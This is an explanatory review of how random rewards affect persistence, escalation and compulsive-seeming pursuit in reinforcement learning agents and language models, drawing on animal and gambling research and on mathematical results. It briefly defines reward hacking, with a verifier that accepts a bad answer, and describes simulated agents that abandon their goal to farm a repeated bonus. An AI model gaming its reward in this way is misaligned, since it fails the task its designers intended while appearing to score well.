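# Random rewards and compulsive or escalating reward pursuit in reinforcement learning agents

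## What random reward, persistence and compulsion mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward may be points in a video game, a mark for a correct answer or the winnings from a bet. It often varies by chance, so the same action in the same situation may be rewarded one time and not the next. The effects of such rewards on animals and people are well documented. Rats keep pressing a lever for longer after the food stops if only some of their earlier presses produced food, and slot machines, which pay out at random, keep people playing a game that loses them money. Whether anything similar happens to artificial agents is a newer question. To answer it, researchers must separate the effect of randomness from the effects of things that tend to come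 with it, such as a bigger prize, a reward that measures the wrong thing, or a reward the agent can trigger whenever it likes.

The research borrows words like "addiction" and "compulsion" from psychiatry. For a program they name patterns of behaviour and imply nothing about experience.

### The learning loop

At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and its environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule, often probabilistic, by which it chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates this loop with a column of five squares. The agent can move up or down from the three middle squares, and the episode ends when it reaches either end square. The only reward is 1 point for entering the bottom square, so the best policy is to move down every time.

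But moving down from the upper squares brings no immediate reward, so the agent needs a value estimate, a learned forecast of the total reward that follows a state or action. That total usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest of the three middle squares, 0.9 from the next and 0.81 from the highest, so the values rise towards the goal. With γ = 0, the upper two squares are worth nothing. With γ = 1, a detour doesn't reduce the total, so both directions from the middle square have the same value.

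The agent learns its estimates from experience. For an action that pays at once and ends the episode, the simplest rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current value estimate and r is the reward just received. The difference r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent adds to its estimate, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old V. If V is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.55, and a reward of 0 on the next attempt lowers it to 0.495. When more rewards lie ahead, r + γV(s′) replaces r, where s′ is the next state.

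If the bottom square instead pays 2 points on half of the arrivals and nothing on the other half, the average is still 1 and the estimate still ends up near 1. The prediction errors shrink to zero under the steady reward, but under the random one they stay at roughly plus or minus 1, and with α = 0.1 the estimate keeps fluctuating around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The rule's long-run target is the mean reward, regardless of spread. If an agent pursues a random reward more strongly than a steady one with the same mean, the cause must therefore be the fluctuation of the estimates, discounting, an added bonus, or some other feature of the algorithm.

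One such feature is exploration. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never find a better one, so designers make it try others. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent still chooses the worse-looking one 5% of the time. If that action is pressing a lever that gives no reward, the agent will keep pressing it at that rate indefinitely, so those presses are not evidence of a fixation.

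Many agents, including language models in training, learn by adjusting the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. The algorithm makes actions more probable when they precede better-than-usual rewards. It often still uses a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward and a learned baseline.

### Where the randomness comes from

A stochastic reward varies by chance even when the agent takes the same action in the same situation. Reward variance is how widely the reward spreads around its average, and this spread can have quite different causes.

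Sometimes chance is part of the task, as in a dice game. Sometimes the designer rewards a behaviour only some of the times it occurs, which psychologists call partial reinforcement. Measurement can also add noise, as when a faulty sensor records an event incorrectly. Murphy also describes cases in which two places look identical to the agent. If only one of them gives a reward, the reward is fully determined by location but looks random to the agent.

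Wrong labels make a reward random only when the errors themselves are random. A verifier is a program or model that marks a language model's answers right or wrong and so supplies the model's training reward. If it errs on a random tenth of answers, the reward is stochastic as well as wrong. A verifier that accepts the same bad answer every time gives a wrong but steady reward, and an agent that learns to produce that answer is reward hacking (obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend) without any randomness in the reward.

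An agent's observations can also be random. Some agents receive an intrinsic reward, computed inside the agent and added to the task's reward, for observations that are new or that they cannot predict. A screen of static is always unpredictable, so an agent watching it can keep receiving this bonus even though the static contributes nothing to the task. Although the static is random, the bonus itself may hardly vary.

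The agent also has to tell noise from change. If a lever that usually pays has failed three times, the cause may be bad luck or a lever that has stopped working. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) describes simulated agents that estimate both kinds of uncertainty and receive a bonus for exploring where reward seems to be shifting. The researchers disabled one agent's ability to register noise, then gave each agent 200 trials at every combination of noise and drift, holding the remaining uncertainty fixed. More noise reduced the intact agent's bonus but increased the noise-blind agent's, because the noise-blind agent mistook noise for real change. Its learning rate also rose with noise when it should have fallen. This mistaken inference is one way a random reward could attract extra attention, and it doesn't require a preference for risk.

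Animal researchers control intermittent reward with schedules of reinforcement, which Silveira, Siqueira and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions*, define as rules for how behaviour can produce rewards. A fixed-ratio 20 schedule rewards every twentieth lever press. A variable-ratio 20 schedule varies the number of presses needed for each reward, with an average of 20. A random-ratio 20 schedule gives every press the same 5% chance of reward, so even after nineteen failures the twentieth press is no more likely to be rewarded than the first. On all ratio schedules, pressing twice as fast produces rewards twice as fast. Interval schedules make a reward available only after some time has passed, so the reward rate levels off as pressing gets faster. An animal on an interval schedule can therefore press much less and lose few rewards. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement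 influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* treats this as a possible artefact when presses are used to measure drug seeking.

A fixed-ratio 20 schedule is intermittent but not random. An experiment that compares rewarding every press with a variable-ratio 20 schedule changes both the frequency of reward and its predictability. Comparing fixed-ratio 20 with variable-ratio 20 isolates the effect of predictability.

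### Persistence, escalation and compulsive pursuit

Psychiatric definitions of compulsion apply only partly to a learning agent. *Defining Compulsive Behavior* (Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2019) found nine original definitions in the research literature and sorted their elements into what the person feels, what an observer can see and what motivates the act. Its own definition rests on a feeling that one "has to" act, together with awareness that the act does not serve one's overall goal. No test can establish that an artificial agent has this feeling or awareness. The observable elements apply to agents reasonably well, and they include repetition, poor fit to the situation, harm to functioning and a habitual manner.

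Persistence is continuing to act for a reward after it has stopped or is no longer worth pursuing. To test for it, an experimenter withdraws the reward and counts how many more attempts the agent makes than exploration alone would produce. The decline in attempts is called extinction. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a test in which an agent chose between a "lever press" that gave a reward of 1 half the time and "leisure" that always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving rewards. The agent kept learning for another 750 trials, and the researchers then measured how likely it still was to press the lever. In one variant, the reward for leisure stayed the same, and in another it was sometimes much larger. The experiment varied the length of training but not the lever's odds during training, so it shows how to measure persistence but not how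 randomness affects it.

In this test, the plain update rule predicts faster extinction after partial reinforcement, whereas animals typically show slower extinction. With α = 0.1 and an alternative worth 0.1, an agent that received a reward of 1 on every press starts extinction with an estimate of 1 and needs 22 unrewarded presses before its estimate falls below the alternative's value. An agent that received the same reward on half its presses starts at about 0.5 and needs only about 16. An artificial agent would need something beyond simple averaging to match the animals.

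Escalation is raising the stake, effort or target as pursuit goes on. A researcher can test for it by recording what the agent does after wins and after losses. Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, did this with more than 10 million rounds by 2,713 players of a commercial dice game. They computed each player's probability of ending a session after a win and after a loss, the change in stake, and the speed of the next move. Players were less likely to stop after wins and raised their stakes, while after losses they only played faster. In the simulated roulette of *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, however, participants placed high bets more often as a losing streak grew.

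So "chasing" can mean several behaviours that do not rise and fall together, and a study that reports only one of them may miss the others. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* points out that the psychiatric criterion in the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 gives neither an amount of money nor a period of time, so whoever builds a measure has to choose both. The betting indices for language models depend on choices like these. Bets also need to be scaled by the agent's funds, because an agent that always bets a tenth of its funds will raise its bet after every win and lower it after every loss without changing its strategy.

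Compulsive pursuit is persistence or escalation that lowers the agent's own long-run return or defeats its task. The test is to compare the reward the agent received with what it would have received by stopping or by doing the task. Lower return and task failure do not always occur together. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed an agent in a grid with a goal that gave a reward once and, opposite it, a "drug" tile that gave a bonus on every visit. The agent spent almost no time on the tile at the two smallest bonuses, but at the two largest it spent 50% and 76% of its time there and gave up the goal. It failed the task, but it may have done fairly well by the reward it was trained on, because repeated bonuses can add up to more than the goal is worth. The bonus did not need to be random to have this effect.

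Discounting can similarly make an optimal agent look like it is failing. In another of Prasad's environments, the agent could take a reward of 0.5 nearby or 1.0 further away, and the near reward is the better choice when the discount factor γ is below about 0.89. An agent with γ = 0.8 that always takes the near reward is maximising its discounted return. This counts as a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to take the far reward, so a study has to state which return it is using.

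Even persistence that leaves an agent worse off can have explanations other than compulsion. George, Ahmed and Gilpin (2022), in *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?*, object that addiction researchers too readily call an animal compulsive when it keeps taking a drug despite punishment. The animal may feel the punishment less, or may never have learned that its own action causes it. Of the studies from the previous two years, only about 46% had checked for differences in sensitivity, and none had checked whether the animals had learned the connection. The same objection applies to learning agents. An agent may persist because its learning rate is low and its estimate of the action's value is still falling, or because it has not tried the alternative since the payoffs changed. An experimenter can rule out the first by running the test for longer and the second by forcing some trials of the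 alternative.

It also helps to know which part of the agent has failed. *Operationalization and measurement of compulsivity across video gaming and gambling behavioral domains* distinguishes behaviour that no longer responds to its outcome from behaviour that serves a strong short-term motive despite long-term harm. These are easy to tell apart in an agent with explicit value estimates. In the first case, the policy keeps choosing an action after its estimated value has fallen, while in the second it chooses the action because the estimate is still high.

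### Isolating the effect of variance

A larger reward and a more variable reward are easy to confuse, because real tasks often supply both at once. Consider four levers:

| Lever | Payment | Average per pull | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 every time | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 on one pull in ten, at random | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 every time | 2 | 0 |
| D | 10 on one pull in five, at random | 2 | 4 |

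An agent that abandons A for D may be pursuing the higher average reward rather than the chance of a jackpot. It would abandon A for C just as readily, since C and D both give twice as much reward as A on average. Only comparing A with B, or C with D, changes the spread while keeping the average the same. Outside the laboratory, options often differ in both. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes environments with "boring areas", such as standing still or driving in circles, where reward is low and predictable, and other areas where it is higher and noisier. Agents there can get stuck in the boring area, so variance can repel an agent as well as attract it.

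A fair test of whether an agent prefers random rewards has to equalise the options' average discounted value, not just their average delay. Suppose two options deliver the same prize, one always after 25 units of time, the other half the time at once and half the time after 50. The average delay is the same. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders* (Doyle, Freeman and Huskinson, 2025) works through this example with the steep early discounting typical of animals and people. An immediate prize keeps its full value of 100 and one delayed by 50 units keeps 15, so the variable option is worth 57.5 on average, while the fixed option is worth 30. The discounting in reinforcement learning also favours the variable option. With γ = 0.9 per unit of time, the fixed delay leaves 7% of the prize's value and the variable delay leaves 50% on average. An agent that prefers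 the variable schedule may therefore just be maximising discounted value.

The effect of random reward can also depend on the alternatives. In one of the monkey experiments that Doyle and colleagues review, an unpredictable schedule increased the choice of cocaine over food when food required 50 or 100 presses, but made no difference when food required 25. A fair comparison of random and steady reward therefore needs equally good alternatives for both groups of agents. Both groups also need the same maximum stake, because an agent that may bet up to 100 can ruin itself faster than one limited to 10, whatever the odds.

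All of this assumes a comparison group that receives steady reward but is otherwise identical. Prasad's work includes a good model for such a control, though for a different behaviour. A penalty for being near threats made agents avoid a risky route completely. When Prasad shuffled the penalties, keeping their size and frequency but breaking their link to the agent's situation, avoidance fell to between 0 and 20%. The equivalent for random reward is to give a second group of agents the first group's average reward on every attempt.

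Two agents with identical code can also turn out differently by chance, because they start from different random weights and meet different experiences, both of which depend on a number called the seed. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN, a widely used neural-network agent, on a simple navigation task in which about 5% of runs went very badly. Their sample of 10 runs contained no bad ones, which has about a 60% chance of happening, so the agent looked better and more reliable than it was. Around 30 runs gave an accurate average. In another task, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal.

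Those stuck agents are what a study of compulsive pursuit is looking for. But one stuck agent under random reward proves little, because some seeds can get stuck under any reward. If one seed in twenty gets stuck, 30 runs will include no stuck agents about a fifth of the time, and an experimenter needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Some routine practices hide such agents completely. One popular summary statistic drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. Many experiments also return an agent to the start after a set number of steps, and Patterson and colleagues found that a cutoff of 200 steps made one algorithm look much better and less variable than longer cutoffs did.

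### Rewards in training and rewards in a prompt

Everything so far assumes that reward changes the agent. With language models, experimenters use "reward" for two different procedures. In Murphy's general scheme, an agent has an internal state, which changes with each new observation, and policy parameters, which a learning algorithm changes more slowly. A language model's parameters are its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Its internal state depends on the text in its prompt.

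When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a verifier or another model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score does not have to appear in any text the model processes. The weight changes remain after the conversation ends and can affect tasks unrelated to the reward.

In a betting experiment on a model that has finished training, the weights stay fixed. The prompt might include the fact that the last bet lost and the balance is now 90 dollars, and the model continues the text with its next decision. It may well respond sensibly to the run of wins and losses, but any tendency it shows was already in the weights, perhaps from human writing about gamblers or perhaps from earlier training on reward. The game's effect disappears when a fresh prompt begins. If such a model raises its bets after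 losing, the result shows how it responds to a history of random rewards, but not that random rewards created that tendency.

An extinction test measures a change in weights if the model is still being trained, but in a finished model it can only measure an adjustment to what the prompt now contains. Having a finished model play a thousand games gives a good estimate of how that model plays. But all the games come from a single training run, so they can't substitute for repeating the training with several seeds.

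## Animal and human experiments on behaviour after rewards stop

After a reward stops, animals that received it only some of the time usually keep responding longer than animals that received it every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Reports of it date back to Lloyd Humphreys in 1939, and Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) became the standard reference on animal behaviour under irregular rewards. *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, calls the effect ubiquitous across species. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) calls it robust and notes that it appears even when both groups responded at the same rate before the reward ended.

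### How long rats hold out

Song and Fellous (2014), in *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*, offered ten rats food pellets with tweezers pushed through a hole in the wall. The tweezers held a pellet on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of trials, and every rat had a separate session for each condition. Each session then continued with empty tweezers, presented every 20 seconds, until the rat had ignored them five times in a row. In 20 trials a rat gets 5 pellets at 25% but 20 at 100%, so the researchers also ran a version with 20 pellets in every condition and between 20 and 80 trials.

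In both versions, the rats persisted longest after 50% reward. With the number of trials fixed, they gave up significantly later than after 25% or 100% reward. With the number of pellets fixed, they gave up significantly later than after 25% or 75%, and also later than after 100% once the researchers adjusted for each rat's general persistence. Persistence therefore rose and then fell as rewards became rarer, which Song and Fellous say is typical of moderate training. After extensive training, they say, persistence keeps rising as rewards become rarer.

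Ten rats is a small sample, and each rat experienced every schedule, with as little as 15 minutes between sessions. Experiments that expose each subject to every schedule sometimes produce the reverse result, with more persistence after constant reward. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) compares two such experiments. In one, rats learned to press one lever after a first signal, which was always rewarded, and another lever after a second signal, which was rewarded half the time. They showed the usual effect, persisting more with the half-rewarded lever. In the other, people saw two colours that signalled different odds of reward but required the same response, and they persisted more with the colour that had always been rewarded. Lowe and colleagues reproduced both results in a simulation that learned to expect missing rewards as well as rewards.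 In the simulated rat experiment, expecting a missing reward became a cue for pressing the half-rewarded lever, which gave that lever an advantage when all rewards stopped. When both colours required the same response, the cue supported the same behaviour under each, and the advantage disappeared.

It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from unpredictability and how much from the lower frequency of reward. Researchers can separate these by making the cue for the steady reward last twice as long. A 24-second cue that always brings food and a 12-second cue that brings it half the time provide the same amount of food per second of cue. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, two experiments with mice found no partial reinforcement effect when these rates were equal. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends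 on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, concluded instead that the effect comes from experience of unrewarded trials and not from the lower rate. If the mouse result holds generally, much of what people attribute to the randomness of rewards is due to their lower frequency.

Persistence after rewards stop is different from escalation. Animals often respond faster or harder for a while when a reward disappears, which psychologists call an extinction burst. Anselme and Güntürkün report that these bursts mostly follow steady reward, that partially rewarded animals don't show them, and that another source of reward prevents them. In one experiment, however, several partially rewarded mice did press a lever faster soon after rewards stopped. Overall, the evidence doesn't support the idea that irregular rewards make animals both persist longer and respond faster or harder.

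### Why the simple value rule fails

The plain update rule predicts the opposite. If a lever paid 1 with probability p in training, the agent's value estimate starts extinction near p, and each unrewarded press multiplies it by 1 − α. After n presses the estimate is

p(1 − α)^n

With α = 0.1 and an alternative worth 0.1, this gives 22 presses for p = 1, 16 for p = 0.5 and 7 for p = 0.2. The agent rewarded most often in training persists longest because its estimate has further to fall. A lower learning rate increases all three numbers without changing their order. With α = 0.01, they become 230, 161 and 69.

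The rule still fails when average rewards are matched, because its estimate settles near the average however much the rewards vary. Under the rule, extinction takes about 22 presses whether a lever gives a reward of 2 half the time or 1 every time, so randomness by itself adds almost nothing to persistence.

The rule would also make the agent repeatedly abandon a working lever worth twice its alternative. With p = 0.2, seven misses in a row lower the estimate from 0.2 to below 0.1, and there is a 21% chance that the next seven presses on a working lever all miss. Gallistel (2012) makes this objection in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective* to theories in which each unrewarded response weakens a learned association. On a sparse schedule, the association would often decay to nothing before the next reward, but real animals keep responding steadily between rewards.

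### Persistence as inference

In Gallistel's account, an animal in extinction is trying to detect whether the odds of reward have changed. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the animal would then persist longer after partial reward. If each response was rewarded with probability p and nothing has changed, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)^n. Suppose the animal gives up when that chance falls below 1%. It would give up after 1 miss if p was 1, after 7 misses if p was 0.5, and after 21 if p was 0.2.

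| Chance of reward in training | Presses before quitting, simple value rule | Misses before quitting, change detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 21 |

When the chance of reward, p, is small, the animal gives up after about 4.6/p misses, so halving p roughly doubles how long it persists. However rare the rewards were, it stops after missing about 4.6 that it would normally have received. Similarly, in pigeon experiments that Gallistel reviews, the birds took more trials to stop pecking when rewards had been rarer, but the number of expected rewards they missed before stopping was about constant.

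Gallistel's own derivation is Bayesian and compares two descriptions of the whole record of rewards. The first assumes a constant probability of reward, which is its only parameter. The second assumes that the probability changed, and it has three parameters: the probability before the change, the probability after it, and the trial on which it happened. The second description can always fit the record at least as well as the first, so the calculation has to penalise its flexibility, which it does by spreading its prior probability over many more combinations of parameter values. The result also depends on how often the animal expects such changes. Gallistel computed how many unrewarded trials it takes before a change becomes more likely than not, for animals that had earned 12 or 96 rewards. That number again rose roughly in proportion to the number of trials per reward in training, although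 the calculated curve bends slightly upwards and the pigeons' curve bends slightly downwards.

On this view, persistence after partial reward need not be a defect. If an agent has learned that a lever gives a reward one time in five, seven misses are only weak evidence that the rewards have stopped, and an agent that leaves at that point will often abandon a lever that still works. Wild animals often face such odds. Anselme and Güntürkün cite hunting success rates of 47% for peregrine falcons, 30% for spotted hyenas and between 14% and 38% for leopards. If each hunt were an independent draw, a hyena following the 1% rule would wait for 13 failures in a row before concluding that something had changed, and the least successful leopards would wait for 31.

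How long it makes sense to wait also depends on how much time and effort another attempt takes, what else is available and how often things change. An animal should wait longer where food sources rarely run out than where they run out every day. The account does not imply that animals always get this right. Replying to critics in *On rationalism and optimality* (2012), Gallistel argued that evolution has probably produced good mechanisms for detecting change, but he rejected the view that animals never behave dysfunctionally.

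Change detection can't fully explain why animals persist after rewards stop. Gallistel also describes an unpublished experiment in which a lever slid into a mouse's cage ten seconds before a food pellet arrived. The mice learned to press the lever and to poke their noses into the food hopper. When the pellets stopped, they soon gave up on the hopper but went on pressing the lever for much longer. They had apparently noticed that the food was gone, so slow detection can't explain the remaining presses. Gallistel suggests that the mice pressed the lever as a form of foraging, to check whether the food had come back, which is plausible but speculative. An experimenter who had recorded only lever presses would have judged the mice far more persistent than one who had recorded only visits to the hopper. Gallistel also concedes that the derivation explains why the number of missed rewards is constant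 but not why the pigeons needed so many.

Gambling is harder for this account to explain. A slot machine keeps paying out, but its average payout is less than the bet from the beginning, so a player who correctly infers that the odds haven't changed still has good reason to leave. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational gamblers to extinguish partially rewarded behaviour, but notes that evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling is sparse. The difference might arise because long exposure to gambling slows extinction, or because people who extinguish slowly gamble more.

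### Two ways to repair the learning rule

An agent can show the effect without carrying out a full Bayesian calculation. Song and Fellous produced it by making the learning rate depend on surprise. In their model, the end of a reliable reward is very surprising and produces a high level of "arousal", which speeds up learning. The end of an unreliable reward is less surprising, so the agent unlearns the reward more slowly.

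A simple version of this idea, applied to the lever, replaces the learning rate α with αp during extinction. With α = 0.1, the agent now quits after 22 presses for p = 1, 32 for p = 0.5 and 35 for p = 0.2. For p = 0.12 it quits after only 16, because its estimate started barely above the value of the alternative. A low starting value makes the agent quit sooner, while a slow learning rate makes it persist longer, and together these effects can produce the rise and fall seen in the rats. Learning more slowly when rewards are noisy is generally sensible, since a single miss then carries little information.

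The simple rule also has to be changed to explain why extinguished behaviour comes back. A rat that learns to press a lever in one room and stops pressing in a second room will often start again on returning to the first. Psychologists call this renewal. The simple rule makes renewal impossible, because extinction erases the value that would bring the behaviour back.

*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish et al., 2007) combines ordinary prediction-error learning, which learns a value for each action in each situation, with a process that sorts the cues the agent observes into situations. When rewards stop and the cues look different from those in training, the agent treats this as a new situation and learns that pressing is worthless there. The value of pressing in the old situation does not change, so the agent starts pressing again if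 the old cues return.

*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* explains that this also accounts for the effect of partial reward if the cues include the time since the last reward. An agent that has always been rewarded has never experienced a run without reward, so the first few misses put it in an unfamiliar situation and it can change its behaviour at once. An agent trained on partial reward has experienced many such runs that ended in a reward, so extinction resembles training until the current run is longer than those. The paper also predicts that if partial reward makes extinction resemble continued training, the agent should revise the old value instead of storing a new one beside it, which should make the behaviour less likely to return. Slow extinction and frequent relapse would then be separate problems, and a schedule that worsened one might reduce the other.

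Redish and colleagues apply their model to relapse and problem gambling. Someone who gives up a drug in a clinic may learn that drug-seeking is pointless there without changing what they learned at home, so returning home can bring the behaviour back. A gambler may treat a losing streak as a different situation from the earlier wins. The losses then don't reduce the value of the winning situation, and the gambler keeps looking for signs that it has returned. This explanation requires only that the gambler mistake luck for a change in the situation, whereas in Redish's 2004 drug model the drug itself distorts the prediction error. Random rewards make this mistake easy because they produce streaks that look like changes.

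### What the alternative is worth

Most extinction experiments make rewards less frequent, which also lowers the average reward. Hochman and Erev, in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), kept the average constant, so their experiment is a cleaner test of variability. They had 24 students choose between two unmarked buttons for 200 trials. One button always gave 8 points. For the first 100 trials, the other button gave one group 9 points every time and gave the other group either 17 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 9. For the last 100 trials, it gave everyone 1 point. After each choice, the students saw how many points each button gave on that trial.

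In the extinction phase, students trained on the variable payment chose the now nearly worthless button 6% of the time, compared with 3% for students trained on the steady payment. This partial reinforcement extinction effect was statistically significant but small. The effect during training was much larger and in the opposite direction. While the button was still the better choice, students chose it 68% of the time when its payments varied and 92% when it paid steadily. Over all 200 trials, variable payment reduced choices of the button from 48% to 36%.

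Students lost 7 points for each of the three extra choices they made during extinction, or about 21 points in total. They lost an average of 1 point for each of the 24 choices they missed during training, so the variable payment lowered their scores about as much by putting them off a good option as by keeping them at a bad one.

In a second experiment with 49 students, Hochman and Erev changed only the value of the other button. Variable payment again reduced overall choices of the first button when the other button paid 5, from 50% to 34%, but increased them when it paid 2, from 51% to 58%. The poor alternative made students more tolerant of the low payments in training and slower to leave the first button in extinction. The pattern held when payments had a 5% chance of switching between the two phases after every trial.

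This may explain why employers have had disappointing results with partial rewards. Hochman and Erev cite a field study in which tree planters were less productive when they were rewarded only some of the time than when they were rewarded every time, even where the partial scheme paid more on average. Planting trees is hard work, so taking a break is an attractive alternative. Laboratory studies that measure only behaviour after rewards stop miss the drop in responding during training.

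Their explanation is that people choose whatever worked best on similar past occasions. In the version that fitted best, two occasions are similar if the last four outcomes form the same sequence of gains and losses, each judged relative to the other button. After four low payments in extinction, every new trial follows four losses. Students trained on steady payment never saw that sequence in training, so all their relevant memories come from extinction. Students trained on variable payment saw it about six times in training, and a payment of 17 sometimes came next. Those few memories can keep them pressing for a while.

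Hochman and Erev also tried a more conventional reinforcement learning model that weights past payments and chooses probabilistically. It fitted the first experiment slightly better than their own model did. For the second experiment, it predicted similar behaviour under both schedules, but variable payment lowered choices of the button with one alternative and raised them with the other. A model can match the average result of one extinction experiment and still mispredict when variable rewards cause persistence.

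The result also suggests offering a better alternative as a remedy, since this reduced pursuit of the variable reward in every phase without changing the reward itself.

### Extinction in artificial agents

The inference argument applies to any agent, biological or not, that tracks both how often a reward comes and whether that frequency has changed. Such an agent should persist longer after rewards stop if they were sparse, while an agent that only averages its rewards should not. For frustration or arousal to have the same effect, a programmer would have to build in something that plays their role. Redish, Song and Lowe, each with colleagues, designed models with the animal findings in mind. These models persist after partial reward, which shows that certain mechanisms are sufficient for persistence, but not that ordinary agents have them.

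Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test on a neural-network agent in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*. They trained DQN agents to navigate a virtual T-shaped maze using camera images. Both arms gave a reward of 1 point, and the left arm gave 10 more during 300 training trials under red light. The extra reward then stopped and the light turned white for another 300 trials. The agents kept choosing the left arm for about 50 trials before their preference gradually faded. When the red light came back for a final 300 trials, still without the extra reward, the preference abruptly returned.

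The cause was experience replay, a standard technique in which the agent stores past experiences and repeatedly learns from random samples of them. Agents that could store 5,000 experiences kept learning from old rewarded trials after the reward ended, while agents that could store only 150 extinguished faster and showed no renewal. A later study of DQN agents, *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, also found that disabling replay prevented renewal. Exploration also mattered. In a second maze, Walther and colleagues' agents had learned a detour around a zone that gave shocks, and those that rarely explored kept taking the detour after the shocks ended.

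The left arm gave its bonus on every visit during training, so the results show that a deep reinforcement learning agent can persist and relapse without any randomness in its reward, but not whether randomness would make either behaviour worse. No known published experiment has trained such agents, or language models, on partial and on full reward and then compared how quickly they stop once the reward ends.

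Some recent studies of language models borrow from the same animal research without testing what happens after rewards stop. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) compares its findings to behaviour under variable-ratio schedules, but its experiment involved no rewards. It followed three models through long runs of routine trials with rare failures, and one model's confidence ratings declined step by step afterwards. The decline did not appear in a second version of the experiment, and the researchers suspect that the model was continuing a pattern in its own earlier text. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) includes conditioning tasks that pair a phrase with complaints about long answers and then test whether the phrase alone makes the model brief, but these tasks have no extinction phase.

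*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) comes closer to an extinction experiment because it changes the models' weights. On mathematical problems, models trained first without rewards and then with them ended up slightly better than models rewarded throughout. Training with rewards first and then without them would be an extinction experiment.

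The result might depend more on the training algorithm than on the reward schedule. Some algorithms for language models compare each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. If the reward disappears for every answer, the differences are all zero, so the reward no longer changes the weights. The behaviour would then persist unchanged, whether the earlier reward had been random or steady. To extinguish it, an experimenter would have to reward some other behaviour, as Hochman and Erev did with their second button.

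## Mathematical results on choosing between steady and variable rewards

The students in Hochman and Erev's experiment chose the better of two buttons less often when its payments varied. Many simple learning programs do the same, although their code has no explicit term for risk. Small mathematical models can show why, because they change the spread of rewards while holding the average constant. They also show two mechanisms that favor random rewards, one of which creates a lasting preference for them.

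### An unlucky draw that stays uncorrected

Suppose a steady lever always pays 0.5 and a coin lever pays 1 or 0 with equal chance. An agent knows what the steady lever pays and estimates the coin lever's value by its average payment so far. It always pulls the lever that looks better, choosing the coin lever in a tie. Half of all such agents get 0 on their first pull of the coin lever. Their estimate drops to 0, so they switch to the steady lever and never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

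An agent that starts with lucky wins on the coin lever stays until its losses outnumber its wins, which eventually happens with fair coin flips. About 25% of agents are still pulling the coin lever after 10 pulls, 8% after 100 and under 1% after 10,000. With the update rule and α = 0.1, a win followed by a loss makes the agent leave, because its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and then falls to 0.495.

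This bias is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. An agent corrects an overestimate by continuing to choose the option, but it avoids options it underestimates, so those errors tend to persist.

Both levers give the same average reward here, so an agent loses nothing by leaving the coin lever. If the coin lever's prize were 1.2, half the agents would still leave after one pull, and each of them would average 0.1 less reward per round from then on.

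Exploration helps, but less than one might expect. With ε fixed at 0.1, an ε-greedy agent pulls the coin lever on 95% of rounds while it looks better and on 5% while it looks worse. Its tally of wins minus losses therefore moves quickly above zero and slowly below, so it lingers below. In the long run, the chance that the coin lever looks better is

√0.05 / (√0.05 + √0.95) ≈ 0.19

and the agent pulls it on about 22% of rounds. With ε = 0.01 that falls to 7%. An agent that was indifferent to variance would pull it half the time.

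### The ε-greedy theorem and two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that this preference becomes total under certain conditions, with the probability that the agent chooses the steady action approaching 1. The exploration rate must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with a rate of 1/t on round t. One action must always give the same reward, and no other action may have a higher average reward. The other actions' rewards must vary continuously and symmetrically around their averages, though the result also holds for two equally likely rewards like the coin lever's.

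The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's payoffs relative to the steady action's. The risky action looks better only while this total is above zero. As time passes, the total's last zero crossing gets further in the past. For the risky action to look better now, the total must have stayed positive since that crossing, while changing on nearly every round. A symmetric random walk stays positive for n steps with probability of only about 1/√(πn), which approaches zero as n grows.

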